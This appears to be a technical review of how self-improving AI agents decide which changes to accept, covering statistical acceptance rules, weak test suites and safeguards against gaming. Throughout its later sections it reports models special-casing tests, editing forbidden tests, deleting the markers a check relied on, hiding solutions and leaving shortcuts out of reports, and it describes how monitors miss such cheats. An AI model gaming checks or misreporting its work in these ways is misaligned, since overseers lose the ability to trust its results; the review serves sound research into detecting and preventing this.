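The Ladder is weaker against a participant with several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of tests the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. An agent that runs many copies of itself could gain the same advantage, so an acceptance rule should keep one record for all the copies.

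An acceptance rule reveals even less if it reports only whether it accepts each candidate. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues prove that feedback of k bits multiplies the chance of a misleading result by at most 2ᵏ. Suppose an agent makes 99 proposals and learns only whether each was accepted. Fewer than 2⁹⁹ different candidates could come up, so the earlier formula gives about 7,200 tests, as it does for a 100-bit edit. If the rule also stops after the seventh acceptance, only about 16 billion candidates could come up, and 2,650 tests are enough. A run like that of AIDE², which kept seven of 99 rewrites, would fit within this limit.

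Agents may not lose much from such sparse feedback. Bertran and colleagues repeated their experiment with agents that were told only whether each model beat the best so far. On all eight datasets, these agents' final models were at least as good as those of agents that saw full scores.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, apply the same counting to a rule that tests whether a new version improves on its predecessor. The rule divides a fixed allowance for error among all possible histories of acceptances and rejections. They tried it on a system in which a language model proposes changes to a program that classifies forest land. Over 30 runs with 2,000 reused tests, a rule that always took the best-scoring candidate accepted about 390 changes, of which 75 brought no real gain. Their stricter rule accepted about 96 changes, all real gains.

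Even so, both rules ended with almost the same improvement, 7.04 and 7.02 percentage points, because the mistaken changes did little lasting damage on this task. Strictness matters more where one bad change can do serious harm, as in a permission check. The proof gives stronger assurance than the 96 changes without a mistake, which are only modest evidence by themselves because the 3/m rule would still allow a mistake rate of about 3%.

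Limited feedback slows overfitting but doesn't stop it. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, proves that a search that can write programs to recognise individual tests can inflate its score by an amount of order √(k/N) after k one-bit comparisons on N tests.

There is also a limit on how many adaptive questions any practical method can answer accurately. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) constructs a questioner that uses accurate answers to recover the hidden sample one item at a time. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) strengthens the result to nearly the best possible. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can accurately answer much more than n² adaptive questions from a sample of n examples, or about a million for a sample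 of 1,000. The Ladder avoids this limit because it gives an accurate score only for the best submission so far, which is all that most acceptance rules need.

Competitions often show less overfitting than these results allow. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions to a photo-quality contest and found that public and private scores differed by no more than chance would explain. But those participants were trying to predict photo quality, and an agent under pressure to get its changes accepted may search harder for quirks of the tests.

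### What the bounds assume

Every guarantee for random tests assumes that the tests come from the same source as the requests the system will handle in use. Gallego describes a case where they did not. A language model was speeding up a cryptographic program, and every test set the parameter d to 2. The model added a fast path for d = 2 that made the program eight times as fast on the tests, but with d = 3 the program ran more slowly than the original. A limit on length would not have prevented this, because the condition "d == 2" takes only a few characters.

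Even a proper random sample will usually miss rare triggers. If one request in a million comes from a suspended user whose permission is still in the store, the faulty permission check has a 99% chance of passing 7,200 random tests. The bound still holds, because it only limits the check's failures to at most 1% of requests. To lower that limit to one in a million by random testing alone, the administrator would need about three million tests per candidate.

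Conditions can also change after the tests. Suppose suspended users make 0.5% of requests and a candidate lets them all in. Its failure rate is at most 0.5%, which is within a 1% limit. If the administrator then suspends many more accounts after a security breach, raising their share of requests to 5%, the failure rate could rise tenfold without any change to the code.

The same example shows that an average reveals little about the worst case. A failure rate of 0.5% could mean that every user occasionally has to repeat a request, or that suspension has stopped working altogether. The administrator can bound the failure rate for suspended users separately by testing only their requests. For one candidate fixed in advance, 300 such tests without a failure put an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate in that group. But the sample has to include people who used the file shortly before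 their suspension. Users suspended before the candidate started storing answers have no saved "allow", so tests on them alone would find nothing wrong.

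## Deciding whether a measured improvement is real

A candidate can pass every test that involves suspended users and still be no better than its predecessor. Most systems judge whether it is better using the greedy gate, which keeps any change that raises the score. This rule accepts many changes that improve nothing, because scores vary by chance and each round is another opportunity for error.

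### How chance gets past the common rule

An agent built on a language model seldom gets the same score twice. *Evolving Agent Interfaces* (2026) reports six evaluations of one unchanged agent on 16 computer tasks, with scores from 41.8% to 59.1%.

Suppose a rule accepts any candidate that scores higher than its predecessor on the test tasks. If a candidate is exactly as good as its predecessor and their results differ on eight tasks, each of those tasks is equally likely to favor either version. The candidate scores higher if at least five favor it, which has a probability of 93/256, or 36%. With ten such candidates and independent results, the rule has about a 99% chance of accepting at least one.

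The measured gains are also too large. Suppose a change makes the agent 3 points worse, and the error in the measured difference is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points. The change looks like an improvement about 16% of the time, and when it does, it appears to add 1.6 points on average. Statisticians call this overstatement the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured it in experiments with a plan fixed in advance. Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions, and the common rule decided which rewrites to keep. When the rule reused the same 16 questions, the final score on them exceeded the accuracy on other questions by 13 to 20 points. With 256 questions, the excess was 1 to 5 points.

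Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, found that good candidates often exist but the selection rule can't identify them. They had a language model write 100 sets of instructions for a command-line agent and tested each set many times. The best set reached a success rate of 57.5%, against an average of 49.2%. In a second collection of 100, comparing two sets on a single trial each identified the better one 49.7% of the time. Having a language model read the trial record did no better. Over whole runs, the scores used for selection rose by 6.9 to 9.0 points, while careful re-evaluation put the real change between −3.2 and +0.4.

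The common rule does less damage where changes have large effects. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) re-examined runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which scores each agent once. The paper estimates that the noise in these scores has a standard deviation of at most about 3.3 points, while the real effects of the edits vary by about 6.4 points.

### Counting wins and regressions

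Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, compare the two versions task by task instead of comparing totals. They count regressions and positive flips, which they call wins, and ignore tasks on which the versions agree. With w wins and ℓ regressions, SAGE accepts the candidate if

w − λℓ > 0

ℓ / (number of tasks the predecessor solved) ≤ τ

p < α

The weight λ, which is at least 1, is the number of wins needed to offset one regression. The limit τ is the largest share of solved tasks that a change may break. The value p is the chance of at least w wins in w + ℓ disagreements if each disagreement is a win with probability λ/(1 + λ), the probability at which weighted gains and losses balance.

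With λ = 1, each disagreement is a fair coin toss. Eight wins and no regressions then give

p = (1/2)⁸ = 1/256 ≈ 0.004

so a candidate that is no better would do this well about once in 256 tries. Five wins and three regressions give p = 93/256 ≈ 0.36, which is no evidence to speak of. At the usual threshold of 0.05, SAGE accepts the change with eight wins and rejects the other, although both raised the score.

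The mix of wins and regressions matters as well as the net gain. Fourteen wins and six regressions also give a net gain of eight tasks, but p is 0.058, just over the threshold. A rise from 27 to 30 solved tasks isn't convincing even in the best case of three wins and no regressions, where p is 1/8. Raising λ to 2 makes the test stricter. Eight wins without a regression still pass, with p = (2/3)⁸ ≈ 0.039, but seven no longer do.

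Wang and colleagues tested SAGE on agents that improve themselves by editing a document of instructions. They compared it with the common rule in 20 settings, using four language models and five benchmarks, and gave both methods the same number of proposed edits. In 19 settings, accepted edits broke a smaller share of already solved tasks under SAGE, and in the other setting the two methods tied. With the model DeepSeek-V4, SAGE reduced this share from 36.5% to zero on LiveMath, a mathematics benchmark, and from 42.8% to zero on OfficeQA, which uses office documents.

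SAGE also reached the higher final score in all 20 settings, by 8.73 points on average. Comparing task by task accounted for 6.20 of those points, and the significance test for the other 2.53. These are large gains for a change to the acceptance rule alone, though the paper doesn't give the values of λ, α and τ that produced them.

SAGE counts all regressions alike, so critical cases such as suspended users still need a separate limit of zero.

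The significance test also assumes that someone chose the candidate before seeing its results. If an agent writes four worthless candidates and submits whichever scores best, the chance of a false acceptance at the 5% level can rise to about 19%.

### Betting on each disagreement

An ordinary significance test needs a fixed number of tasks. A tester who checks the result after every task and stops at the first favourable one will accept too many worthless candidates. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) describes a rule that allows such checks and treats the comparison as a series of bets.

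The tester starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets half the current total on the candidate each time the two versions get different results on a task. A win for the candidate multiplies the total by 1.5, and a regression halves it. PACE accepts the candidate as soon as the total reaches 20, and rejects it if the tasks run out first.

If the candidate is no better than its predecessor, the bets are at best fair, so the expected total never rises above 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the total ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, or 5%, however often the tester checks the total.

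Eight straight wins are enough, because 1.5⁸ is 25.6, whereas seven give only 17.1. With one regression it takes ten wins. The table compares the betting total with p from the coin-toss test:

| Wins | Regressions | p with λ = 1 | Betting total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.031 | 7.6 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.004 | 25.6 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.011 | 19.2 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.006 | 28.8 |
| 14 | 6 | 0.058 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.363 | 0.95 |

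Because PACE allows testing to stop at any time, it requires more evidence than the coin-toss test at the same 5% level, which would accept five straight wins.

ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen models that solve school mathematics problems. Another language model proposed one edit to their instructions per round. The acceptance rule reused the same 40 problems, and a separate set of 120 showed whether each accepted edit had helped. In the main experiment, the starting instructions contained one deliberately harmful sentence, so each run had one large improvement to find among many useless edits.

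Over five random seeds, the common rule accepted about three edits per run, and 30% to 42% of them were false acceptances. PACE accepted only the real improvement. With the smaller model, both rules ended with the same accuracy. With the larger model, PACE gained 74 points with little variation between runs. The common rule gained 54 on average and varied a great deal because it sometimes accepted a harmful edit.

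In another experiment, the models chose their words partly at random and no large improvement was available. The common rule accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of those were false acceptances. PACE accepted fewer than one edit per run.

In both experiments, an ordinary paired test on a fixed number of problems did about as well as PACE, so the results support paired testing more than betting. The benefit of betting was mainly that it needed about 18% fewer evaluations than the common rule. PACE can also miss part of a smaller gain. When ZayxShawn made the harmful sentence milder, so that removing it was worth about 18 points, PACE gained 14.

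The 5% limit applies to each decision separately, not to the whole run. If an agent proposed 99 worthless changes (AIDE² made 99 proposals), PACE could accept about five on average. The proof also doesn't cover what the agent learns from reusing the same 40 problems to develop later candidates.

### One error budget for the whole run

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit the chance that a system ever makes a false acceptance. They replace the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test, and divide a total allowance for error, δ, among all attempts. Attempt k gets a level αₖ, which the rule has to fix before seeing that attempt's results. Suppose that, whatever happened earlier, the test accepts a candidate that is no better with a chance of at most αₖ. Then

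P(at least one false acceptance) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … ≤ δ

The proof uses only the fact that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. The attempts don't have to be independent, so each candidate may build on earlier ones. If the score also keeps the same meaning throughout, the probability that every accepted change is a real improvement is at least 1 − δ.

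When nobody knows how many attempts there will be, the levels have to shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. One schedule that does this is

αₖ = δ / [k(k + 1)]

Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the first k levels add up to δ × k/(k + 1), which is always less than δ. With δ = 0.05, the first attempt gets a level of 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the hundredth about 0.0005%. Failed attempts use up their share too, and restarting the program must not reset the count.

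To use this schedule, a betting test accepts attempt k when the total reaches 1/αₖ. If each bet is half the current total, the first attempt needs ten straight wins and the hundredth needs 31. If the administrator knows there will be at most 100 attempts, an equal split sets every αₖ to 0.05%, and 19 straight wins are enough on any attempt.

For a test with a fixed number of tasks, Wu and colleagues give a number n that is large enough to detect a true gain of μ with a chance of at least 1 − β:

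n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/β))²

By this formula, detecting a gain of two percentage points with 90% probability when δ is 0.05 takes about 59,000 paired tests at the first attempt and 126,000 at the hundredth. So many tests are needed mainly because the gain is small, since halving μ quadruples n, while going from the first attempt to the hundredth only roughly doubles it.

The formula is conservative because it allows for the largest possible variation in scores. If the two versions disagree on only 10% of tasks, a test that counts wins and regressions needs roughly 2,600 tasks at the first attempt and 8,100 at the hundredth, by a standard approximation. Few self-improving agents have that many tasks either.

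Wu and colleagues tested the error budget on a small problem where they could calculate the true effect of every change. A program estimated the areas under 36 curves, and the system could change how finely the program divided each curve. The score was the share of areas the program estimated to within a set error. They ran 2,000 simulations of 40 rounds. A rule that accepted any gain on eight randomly drawn tests made at least one false acceptance in 76.5% of runs. With the budget, no run had a false acceptance. The budget also raised the average final score from 75.8% to 77.7%, but it needed 8.9 times as many evaluations.

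Testing every candidate at a constant 5% level also produced no false acceptances there, ended with almost the same score and cost slightly less. The budget's only advantage in this experiment was therefore its guarantee. In simulations with weaker improvements, the budget reduced the share of runs with a false acceptance from about 4% to 0.15%, but it also reduced the number of real improvements accepted per run from 1.30 to 0.32. Nearly all the false acceptances it prevented involved changes with no effect.

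The paper first appeared in October 2025, and its revised version no longer presents several of the original learning results as proven improvements. The revision adds a short trial in which an image classifier was retrained twice. Each decision used 25,000 images drawn at random, with repeats, from a fixed pool. The first candidate had 3,941 wins and 954 regressions, which met the rule for acceptance. The second had looked 0.43 points better during development, but it had 401 wins and 405 regressions and was rejected. A later test on separate images estimated its true advantage at about 0.04 points.

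The guarantee requires that each attempt use fresh random draws or a method designed for reused tests, such as that of Sun and colleagues, and that the agent can't change the tests, the rule or the record of the budget. Even then, the shrinking levels can stop progress. Wu and colleagues prove that if each attempt uses at most a fixed number of independent yes-or-no results, a rule of this kind will accept only finitely many changes, however many good ones the agent proposes.

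Later work tries to provide such guarantees with fewer evaluations or make them less strict. *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (2026) scores the predecessor once on each task, reuses that score for every candidate, and stops when the evidence is clear. This allowed three times as many rounds for the same number of evaluations. Gao and colleagues control a "false evolution rate", modelled on the false discovery rate (the expected share of findings that are false). A limit on this rate can allow some false acceptances in a long run. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) combines betting-style tests with a shrinking budget, and notes that its rule may keep rejecting changes indefinitely.

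### Harmful changes and missed improvements

A low false-acceptance rate is meaningful only if the rule also keeps good changes, because a rule that rejects everything never makes a false acceptance. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, measured both in a simulated trading task where agents write and revise their own instructions. They compared open acceptance with a rule that also checked for improvement and regressions, then tested every candidate on situations that had not been used to make the choice.

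| Measure | Open acceptance | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes accepted | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Better candidates missed | 0.0% | 16.5% |
| Accepted changes that helped | 9.3% | 29.5% |
| Helpful candidates accepted | 52.9% | 41.9% |
| Validation agreed with the later test | 56.9% | 55.8% |

The last row suggests why safeguards block helpful changes as well as harmful ones. The safeguards did not make the validation results better at predicting which candidates would help. Lin and colleagues conclude that they worked mainly by accepting fewer changes. The agents with safeguards still performed better on average in new situations, so in this task the harm avoided outweighed the improvements missed.

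In Hu and Tang's experiments, however, neither of two more careful rules beat the common rule over whole runs. When two models were learning to classify questions, a coin-toss test like SAGE's with λ = 1 ended 7.4 points below the common rule for one model and 12.3 points below it for the other. Most of the first rewrites on that task were real improvements, and a strict test on a small set of questions misses many of those.

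Hu and Tang also suggest that reusing the same questions may make the common rule stricter than it looks. Once a version is accepted partly through luck, later candidates must beat its inflated score. Hu and Tang fixed their plan in advance and did eight runs per setting, so their study should be weighed seriously against SAGE's 20 out of 20, although it covered only short instructions and small models.

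Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, explain how a safeguard can block progress as an agent gets better. ("Harness" is another word for scaffold.) Let Z be the share of tasks the agent fails, L the amount that changes on those tasks add to the overall score, and δ now the average change allowed on tasks it already solves. Then

overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z)δ

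The rule accepts a candidate only if this lower limit is above zero after allowing for measurement error. Suppose δ is 5 points. If the agent fails 40% of tasks, the candidate must gain more than 3 points on those tasks. If the agent fails only 2%, the candidate must gain more than 4.9 points, but fixing every failure would add only 2, so no candidate can pass, even one that breaks nothing.

Cai and colleagues get past this ceiling by measuring how much each candidate loses on solved tasks, instead of assuming that it loses the full amount allowed. But confirming small gains still takes many test runs. In the worst case, the expected number of runs grows at least in proportion to 1/u, where u is the distance from a perfect score.

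An experiment with programming tasks shows that a strict rule can reject many changes that meet the target. Only two of 288 proposed changes to an agent's scaffold passed validation on 48 tasks, but repeated runs on other tasks gave a rough estimate that about a third met the target. One candidate appeared to add 14.6 points on failed tasks, but was rejected because the lower limit of that estimate was 3.8 points and the rule required 5. Later runs put its overall gain on the audit tasks at no less than 5.6 points.

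The test should be stricter when a mistake would do more harm. For a change to the permission check, the administrator can accept many missed speed-ups to avoid one bad version. For the wording of progress messages, where a bad change is easy to notice and undo, the common rule with a larger set of tasks may be good enough. Either way, Hu and Tang recommend reporting results on tasks not used for selection. In their experiments, scoring the first and latest versions on 64 such questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

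### Whether the score measures the right thing

SAGE, PACE and Statistical Gödel Machines all test whether a gain in the score is real, but none of them can test whether the score measures what people want. Suppose the agent's score counts tasks finished within a time limit, and the candidate that stores permission answers has 40 wins and no regressions, giving a p-value of about one in a trillion. PACE would accept it after eight wins, and the error budget would allow it at the first attempt. The agent would be faster, as all three rules indicate, but the new version would still let in suspended users.

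Demanding strong evidence can favour changes that exploit a fault in the scoring, because they may raise the score on most tasks at once. Zeng and colleagues examined 27 cases in which self-improving agents had reportedly gained more than 3 points. Adding a single sentence to the original instructions reproduced a median of 90% of the gain. The sentence typically suited a quirk of the scoring, such as a grader that gave credit for only one answer format. When they repaired the faulty evaluations, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

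Two of SAGE's five benchmarks, LiveMath and SpreadsheetBench, were among the benchmarks with unusually large gains, so some of SAGE's higher scores may also reflect such shortcuts. Testing on more tasks of the same kind would not have exposed the shortcuts, just as running another thousand timed tasks would only make the case for the stored permissions look stronger.

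## Changes that pass the tests and defeat their purpose

A candidate can earn a high score without doing what the tests were meant to check. The tests may be too weak to expose its faults, the candidate may contain the answers, or it may have altered the apparatus that measures it. The permission check could go wrong in each of these ways. The version that stores answers, as before, passes any suite of single-request tests. A version that looks up the facts every time for "test_user_1" but stores answers for everyone else passes even a suite that suspends that user between two requests. If the tests take their results from a log that the check writes, a version that opens a forbidden file but logs "refused" also passes.

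### Tests that are too weak

Researchers first studied this problem at length in automatic program repair, where software searches for a change that fixes a bug. GenProg, an early repair system, tried variants of a faulty program, guided by tests that reproduced the bug and tests of behaviour that already worked. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, recount that Qi and colleagues re-ran archived patches of this kind in 2015. Some patches failed the tests once the researchers checked the results properly, and others passed but broke the program's functionality.

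Smith and colleagues used one set of tests to repair small programs automatically and a second set, written independently, to judge the repairs. Stronger tests during the repair led to better results on the second set. The automatic patches fitted the first set better than the second, but so did patches by novice programmers, so the problem was not limited to automatic search. Trimming the patches to the smallest change that still passed did not fix the problem.

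SWE-bench, the set of real problem reports on which the Darwin Gödel Machine selected its agents, has the same weakness. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) describes a tool that looks for inputs on which a passing patch and the official fix behave differently. Wu, Feng and colleagues report that it found such differences in 260 of 877 passing patches. They inspected 77 of these and judged 22 wrong and four right, but could not decide about the other 51. From this they estimated that about 11.0% of passing patches are wrong, counting only the confirmed errors. If all the undecided patches were wrong too, the figure would be about 31%.

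SWE-ABS (2026) wrote stronger tests and applied them to 11,041 patches that had passed the original ones. The new tests rejected 2,184 patches, about 20%. According to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), this changed the rank of all 30 leading systems. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) examined Claude Opus 4.8, which passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of 500 tasks. Other language models then tried to write a test that the official fix passes and the model's patch fails. They succeeded for nearly a third of the passing patches, which lowered the model's score to 58.2%.

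The evaluation organisation METR had four maintainers of three software projects review 296 contributions by AI agents, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) concludes that maintainers would turn down roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for inconsistency in their decisions. The agents date from 2024 and 2025, and they could not revise their work after criticism.

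These shares measure different things. A patch that differs from the official fix is not always wrong, and a maintainer may reject working code because it is hard to read. I would treat 11% as a cautious estimate of outright errors by the systems in the first audit, and the higher figures as a sign of how much the tests leave unchecked. Both are large compared with the gains of a few points on which many acceptance decisions are based.

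### Memorised answers and special cases

A model may have been trained on the answers to a public test. OpenAI stopped relying on SWE-bench Verified, the screened version of SWE-bench, partly because its tasks had appeared in training data. Models from three companies (Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2) were each able to recall some of the original fixes from memory, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*. A remembered fix may be correct, but it doesn't show how the agent would handle a new task.

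Code written only to pass the visible tests is usually hard to tell from an honest solution. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) therefore uses tasks that no honest solution can pass. The tasks come from two coding benchmarks, with tests that a language model altered to contradict the task descriptions. In one version, a single test requires a wrong answer, such as that 7 is not prime. In the other, two tests require different results for the same input. The instructions are to follow the description and to stop and report any faulty test, so an agent that passes has cheated.

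On SWE-bench tasks with one wrong value, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. On the shorter, self-contained problems of LiveCodeBench, the figure was 2.9%. Zhong and colleagues found four methods:

- editing the tests, which the instructions forbade
- returning an object that counts as equal to whatever a test compares it with
- counting calls, so that the same input gets different answers at different times
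- recognising the test's input and returning the value the test expects

Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods.

The newest rates come from *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026), which ran three current Claude models on the LiveCodeBench tasks. Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7% of the impossible tasks, Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%. All the passes relied on special cases, and all were on tasks with one wrong value, where Sonnet's rate was 43%. In 16 of 55 cheats, the model included the special case in the first code it wrote, before running any tests. Opus is the strongest of the three models but passed far fewer impossible tasks than Sonnet, so the tendency does not simply grow with ability. Ghosh tested only one company's models, on the benchmark where models had cheated least in 2025, so these rates may understate how often current agents cheat.

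In other settings, however, frontier models still cheat often, according to *CheatBench* (2026), which covers ten categories of task from mathematical research to office work. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that when METR tested the model, the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to conceal what it had done. METR's estimate of how long a task the model can complete ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR counted the cheating.

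Small changes in prompt wording greatly affect how often models cheat. GPT-5 cheated on up to 92% of the contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks with a loose prompt and on 1% with the strictest one. When Ghosh added "Do not special-case tests to make them pass" to the prompt, Sonnet's cheats on 60 tasks fell from 22 to one. Adding "This session is recorded" instead cut them to six. An agent that edits its own prompts could delete such a sentence, and a score that counts passed tests would reward the deletion.

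*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports that seeing a teammate's accepted cheat can lead an agent to cheat, which is a risk in any system whose agents read the record of earlier attempts. One model, gpt-5.6-luna, cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone and 94% of the time after it saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 never did so in 84 cases. Merely telling a single gpt-5.6-luna agent that code which passes the visible tests is accepted led to cheating in 30 of 68 cases, and an agent that knows its acceptance rule is in much the same position. Rejecting cheats did not fully prevent further cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them, nearly always marked as rejected, cheated too.

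### A variant that removed the markers

The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a clear example of altered measurement. Its agents ran on a language model that sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without calling the tool. In one log, the model wrote that six tests had passed when it had run none. According to Sakana AI, these logs became part of the agent's context, so the agent later treated its changes as having passed.

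Zhang and colleagues asked the system to stop the agent from inventing tool calls. They had the agent's code add special markers to the log whenever it really used a tool. A model that invents a tool call imitates the real ones, markers included, so a marker in the model's ordinary text showed that the call was invented. Each version of the agent ran on three tasks and could score up to 2.0. It earned up to one point for a log free of invented calls and, only if the log had none, up to one more for using tools in every call to the model.

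Over 150 rounds, one version reached a score of 1.67 honestly, through a series of modifications that improved the logging of tool use and tried ways of stopping the model from inventing tool calls, such as deleting invented calls from the output. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, against explicit instructions, and recorded tool use in a different format. The model could still invent tool calls, but the check could no longer detect them. A greedy gate would have selected this version over the honest one.

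Sakana AI's team noticed the missing markers because the system keeps a traceable record of every change. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking functions from the agent while it edited itself, and they saw this kind of gaming more often when they left the functions visible. Hiding them was not enough, because the check depended on markers in code the agent could edit. Qi and colleagues had found a similar problem in 2015, in a set-up for repairing the interpreter for PHP, a programming language. The set-up used the patched interpreter to help check its own test results.

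### Defences against each cause

No single defence covers all three causes:

| Defence | Weak tests | Memorised or special-cased answers | Altered measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests the agent never sees | Only where they check more than the visible ones | Yes, unless the answers leak | No |
| Newly generated tests | In part | Yes, if the inputs are new | No |
| Evaluator and records that no candidate can edit | No | No | Yes |
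| Reading the changes | Sometimes | Usually | Usually |
| Trying different tasks | Rarely | Yes | Yes, with a separate measurement |

When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, since an agent can't write a special case for a value it has never seen. But the agents also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Giving them read-only access to the tests restored their performance and stopped them from editing the tests, but not from writing special cases. SWE-bench has always hidden its tests, and the audits still found wrong patches. A hidden test helps with a weak suite only if it covers the missing requirement.

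SWE-ABS showed that newly generated tests can reach behaviour that earlier tests missed, but the new tests can also be faulty. SWE-ABS checked its additions, found tests in 53 of 500 tasks that were tied to details of the official fix, and revised or removed them. Tests from the agent's own workflow are weaker still, because they can share the agent's misreading of the task. In one experiment that Wu, Feng and colleagues describe, 50 of the 229 Claude 3.7 Sonnet patches that passed generated tests failed the withheld ones, as did 58 of 176 for GPT-4o.

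The remedy for altered measurement is to keep the measuring apparatus out of the system's reach. Wu and colleagues, whose Statistical Gödel Machines limit false acceptances over a whole run, call this apparatus the protected verification layer. It comprises the evaluator, access to the test data, the code that applies the acceptance rule, and the record of the remaining error budget. No candidate may bypass or rewrite any of these, so the system is not free to rewrite every part of itself. Changing the layer requires a separate argument, because a test result obtained under the old rule does not justify replacing that rule.

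Ghosh built such a layer for coding agents. Each agent works in a sealed container without network access. A program outside the container signs a record of every tool call, and when the agent has finished, the tester copies its files and runs hidden tests on the copy. In three runs, Sonnet replaced the impossible test with one that always passes, ran the suite and then restored the original, which was visible only in the record. But fixed rules applied to the record caught only 27 of the 55 special cases, because nothing about the measurement had changed.

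A protected evaluator can still be wrong. When the UTBoost project corrected the program that reads SWE-bench's test logs, the results of 79 patches in the Verified set changed, although no patch or test had changed. The protection also has to cover the source of the evaluator's evidence, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine's markers.

Reading the changes works well when they are short. A language model that Ghosh used as a judge caught all 55 special cases, and also caught 140 cheats that Ghosh had scripted, some disguised in encoded text. It flagged five of 202 honest solutions, but all five contained something questionable, such as a forbidden attempt to use the network. The monitors that Zhong and colleagues tried caught 86% to 89% of cheats on LiveCodeBench, but only 42% to 65% on the longer SWE-bench tasks. A reader can recognise a special case without knowing much about the program, but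 has to know the policy on suspensions to see what is wrong with a stored answer.

Asking the agent what it did takes less work than reading its code. When Ghosh asked for a final report, the models disclosed the special case in all 55 cases, but when no report was requested, Sonnet and Opus mentioned it in none of 52. An acceptance rule could require such a report, but if it rejects every change whose report mentions a shortcut, it will favour versions of the agent that leave shortcuts out of their reports.

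The last defence is to test whether a gain carries over to other models and benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues took the agent that had evolved on SWE-bench with one language model and ran it with two others. It solved 59.5% of tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent, and 33.0% with o3-mini, compared with 23.0%. The agent that had evolved on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. This was a much smaller gain than it had made on Polyglot. Special cases for one benchmark could not have produced these results, but a fault that raises the score everywhere, such as the stored permission answers, also carries over.

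### Whether better tests would be enough

One could reasonably object that most of these failures come from poor tests and that better tests would fix them. Smith and colleagues got better repairs from stronger test suites. Ma and colleagues went further and gave Claude Opus 4.8 a correct formal specification of each task, which covers every input rather than a sample. Its success rate on the hidden tests rose from 85.0% to about 95%, and nearly all of those solutions also passed a check against the specification.

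Writing the specifications was the hard part. Ma and colleagues wrote theirs with access to the official fix. When the model had to write its own specifications, it did no better than with none, and only about 56% of them passed an audit. Most of the failures omitted part of the required behaviour. An administrator who forgets about suspensions will leave them out of a formula as easily as out of a test suite.

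The usual reply to the objection is that a stronger search finds subtler gaps in the tests. Running more tests on a fixed set of patches can only reduce the number that pass, which is what the audits measured. But an agent that searches again with the new tests in place produces different patches. If the administrator adds a test that suspends a user between two requests, the agent could propose a version that clears its store after every suspension but not when someone leaves a group. That version would pass the new test but let former group members keep their access.

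Experiments give this reply moderate support. Long and Rinard studied two classical repair systems and found that wrong patches that pass the tests outnumber correct ones by orders of magnitude. Widening the search led to fewer correct repairs, because the systems accepted an early passing patch, which was more often wrong. In the experiment with generated tests, the models then revised their patches in response to test results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's passing patches rose from 229 to 251, and the number of these that failed the withheld tests rose from 50 to 64, a net gain of eight correct patches and 14 wrong ones. GPT-4o had a net gain of nine correct patches and 13 wrong ones. More search against the same tests therefore produced more correct patches, but it also increased the share of passing patches that were wrong.

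Those models are old, and none of these studies tracked what happens over many rounds as both the tests and the search improve. Ghosh's results also count against the idea that a more capable model must cheat more. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that better tests remove many false passes, and no audit so far has found a suite that removes them all. Better tests also don't help when a candidate writes the evidence used to judge it, so the version that removed the markers would have scored just as well on 3,000 tasks as on three.

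## Keeping the acceptance rule sound over many changes

An acceptance decision depends on the tests and policy in force when it is made. Both can change while the accepted version is still in use.

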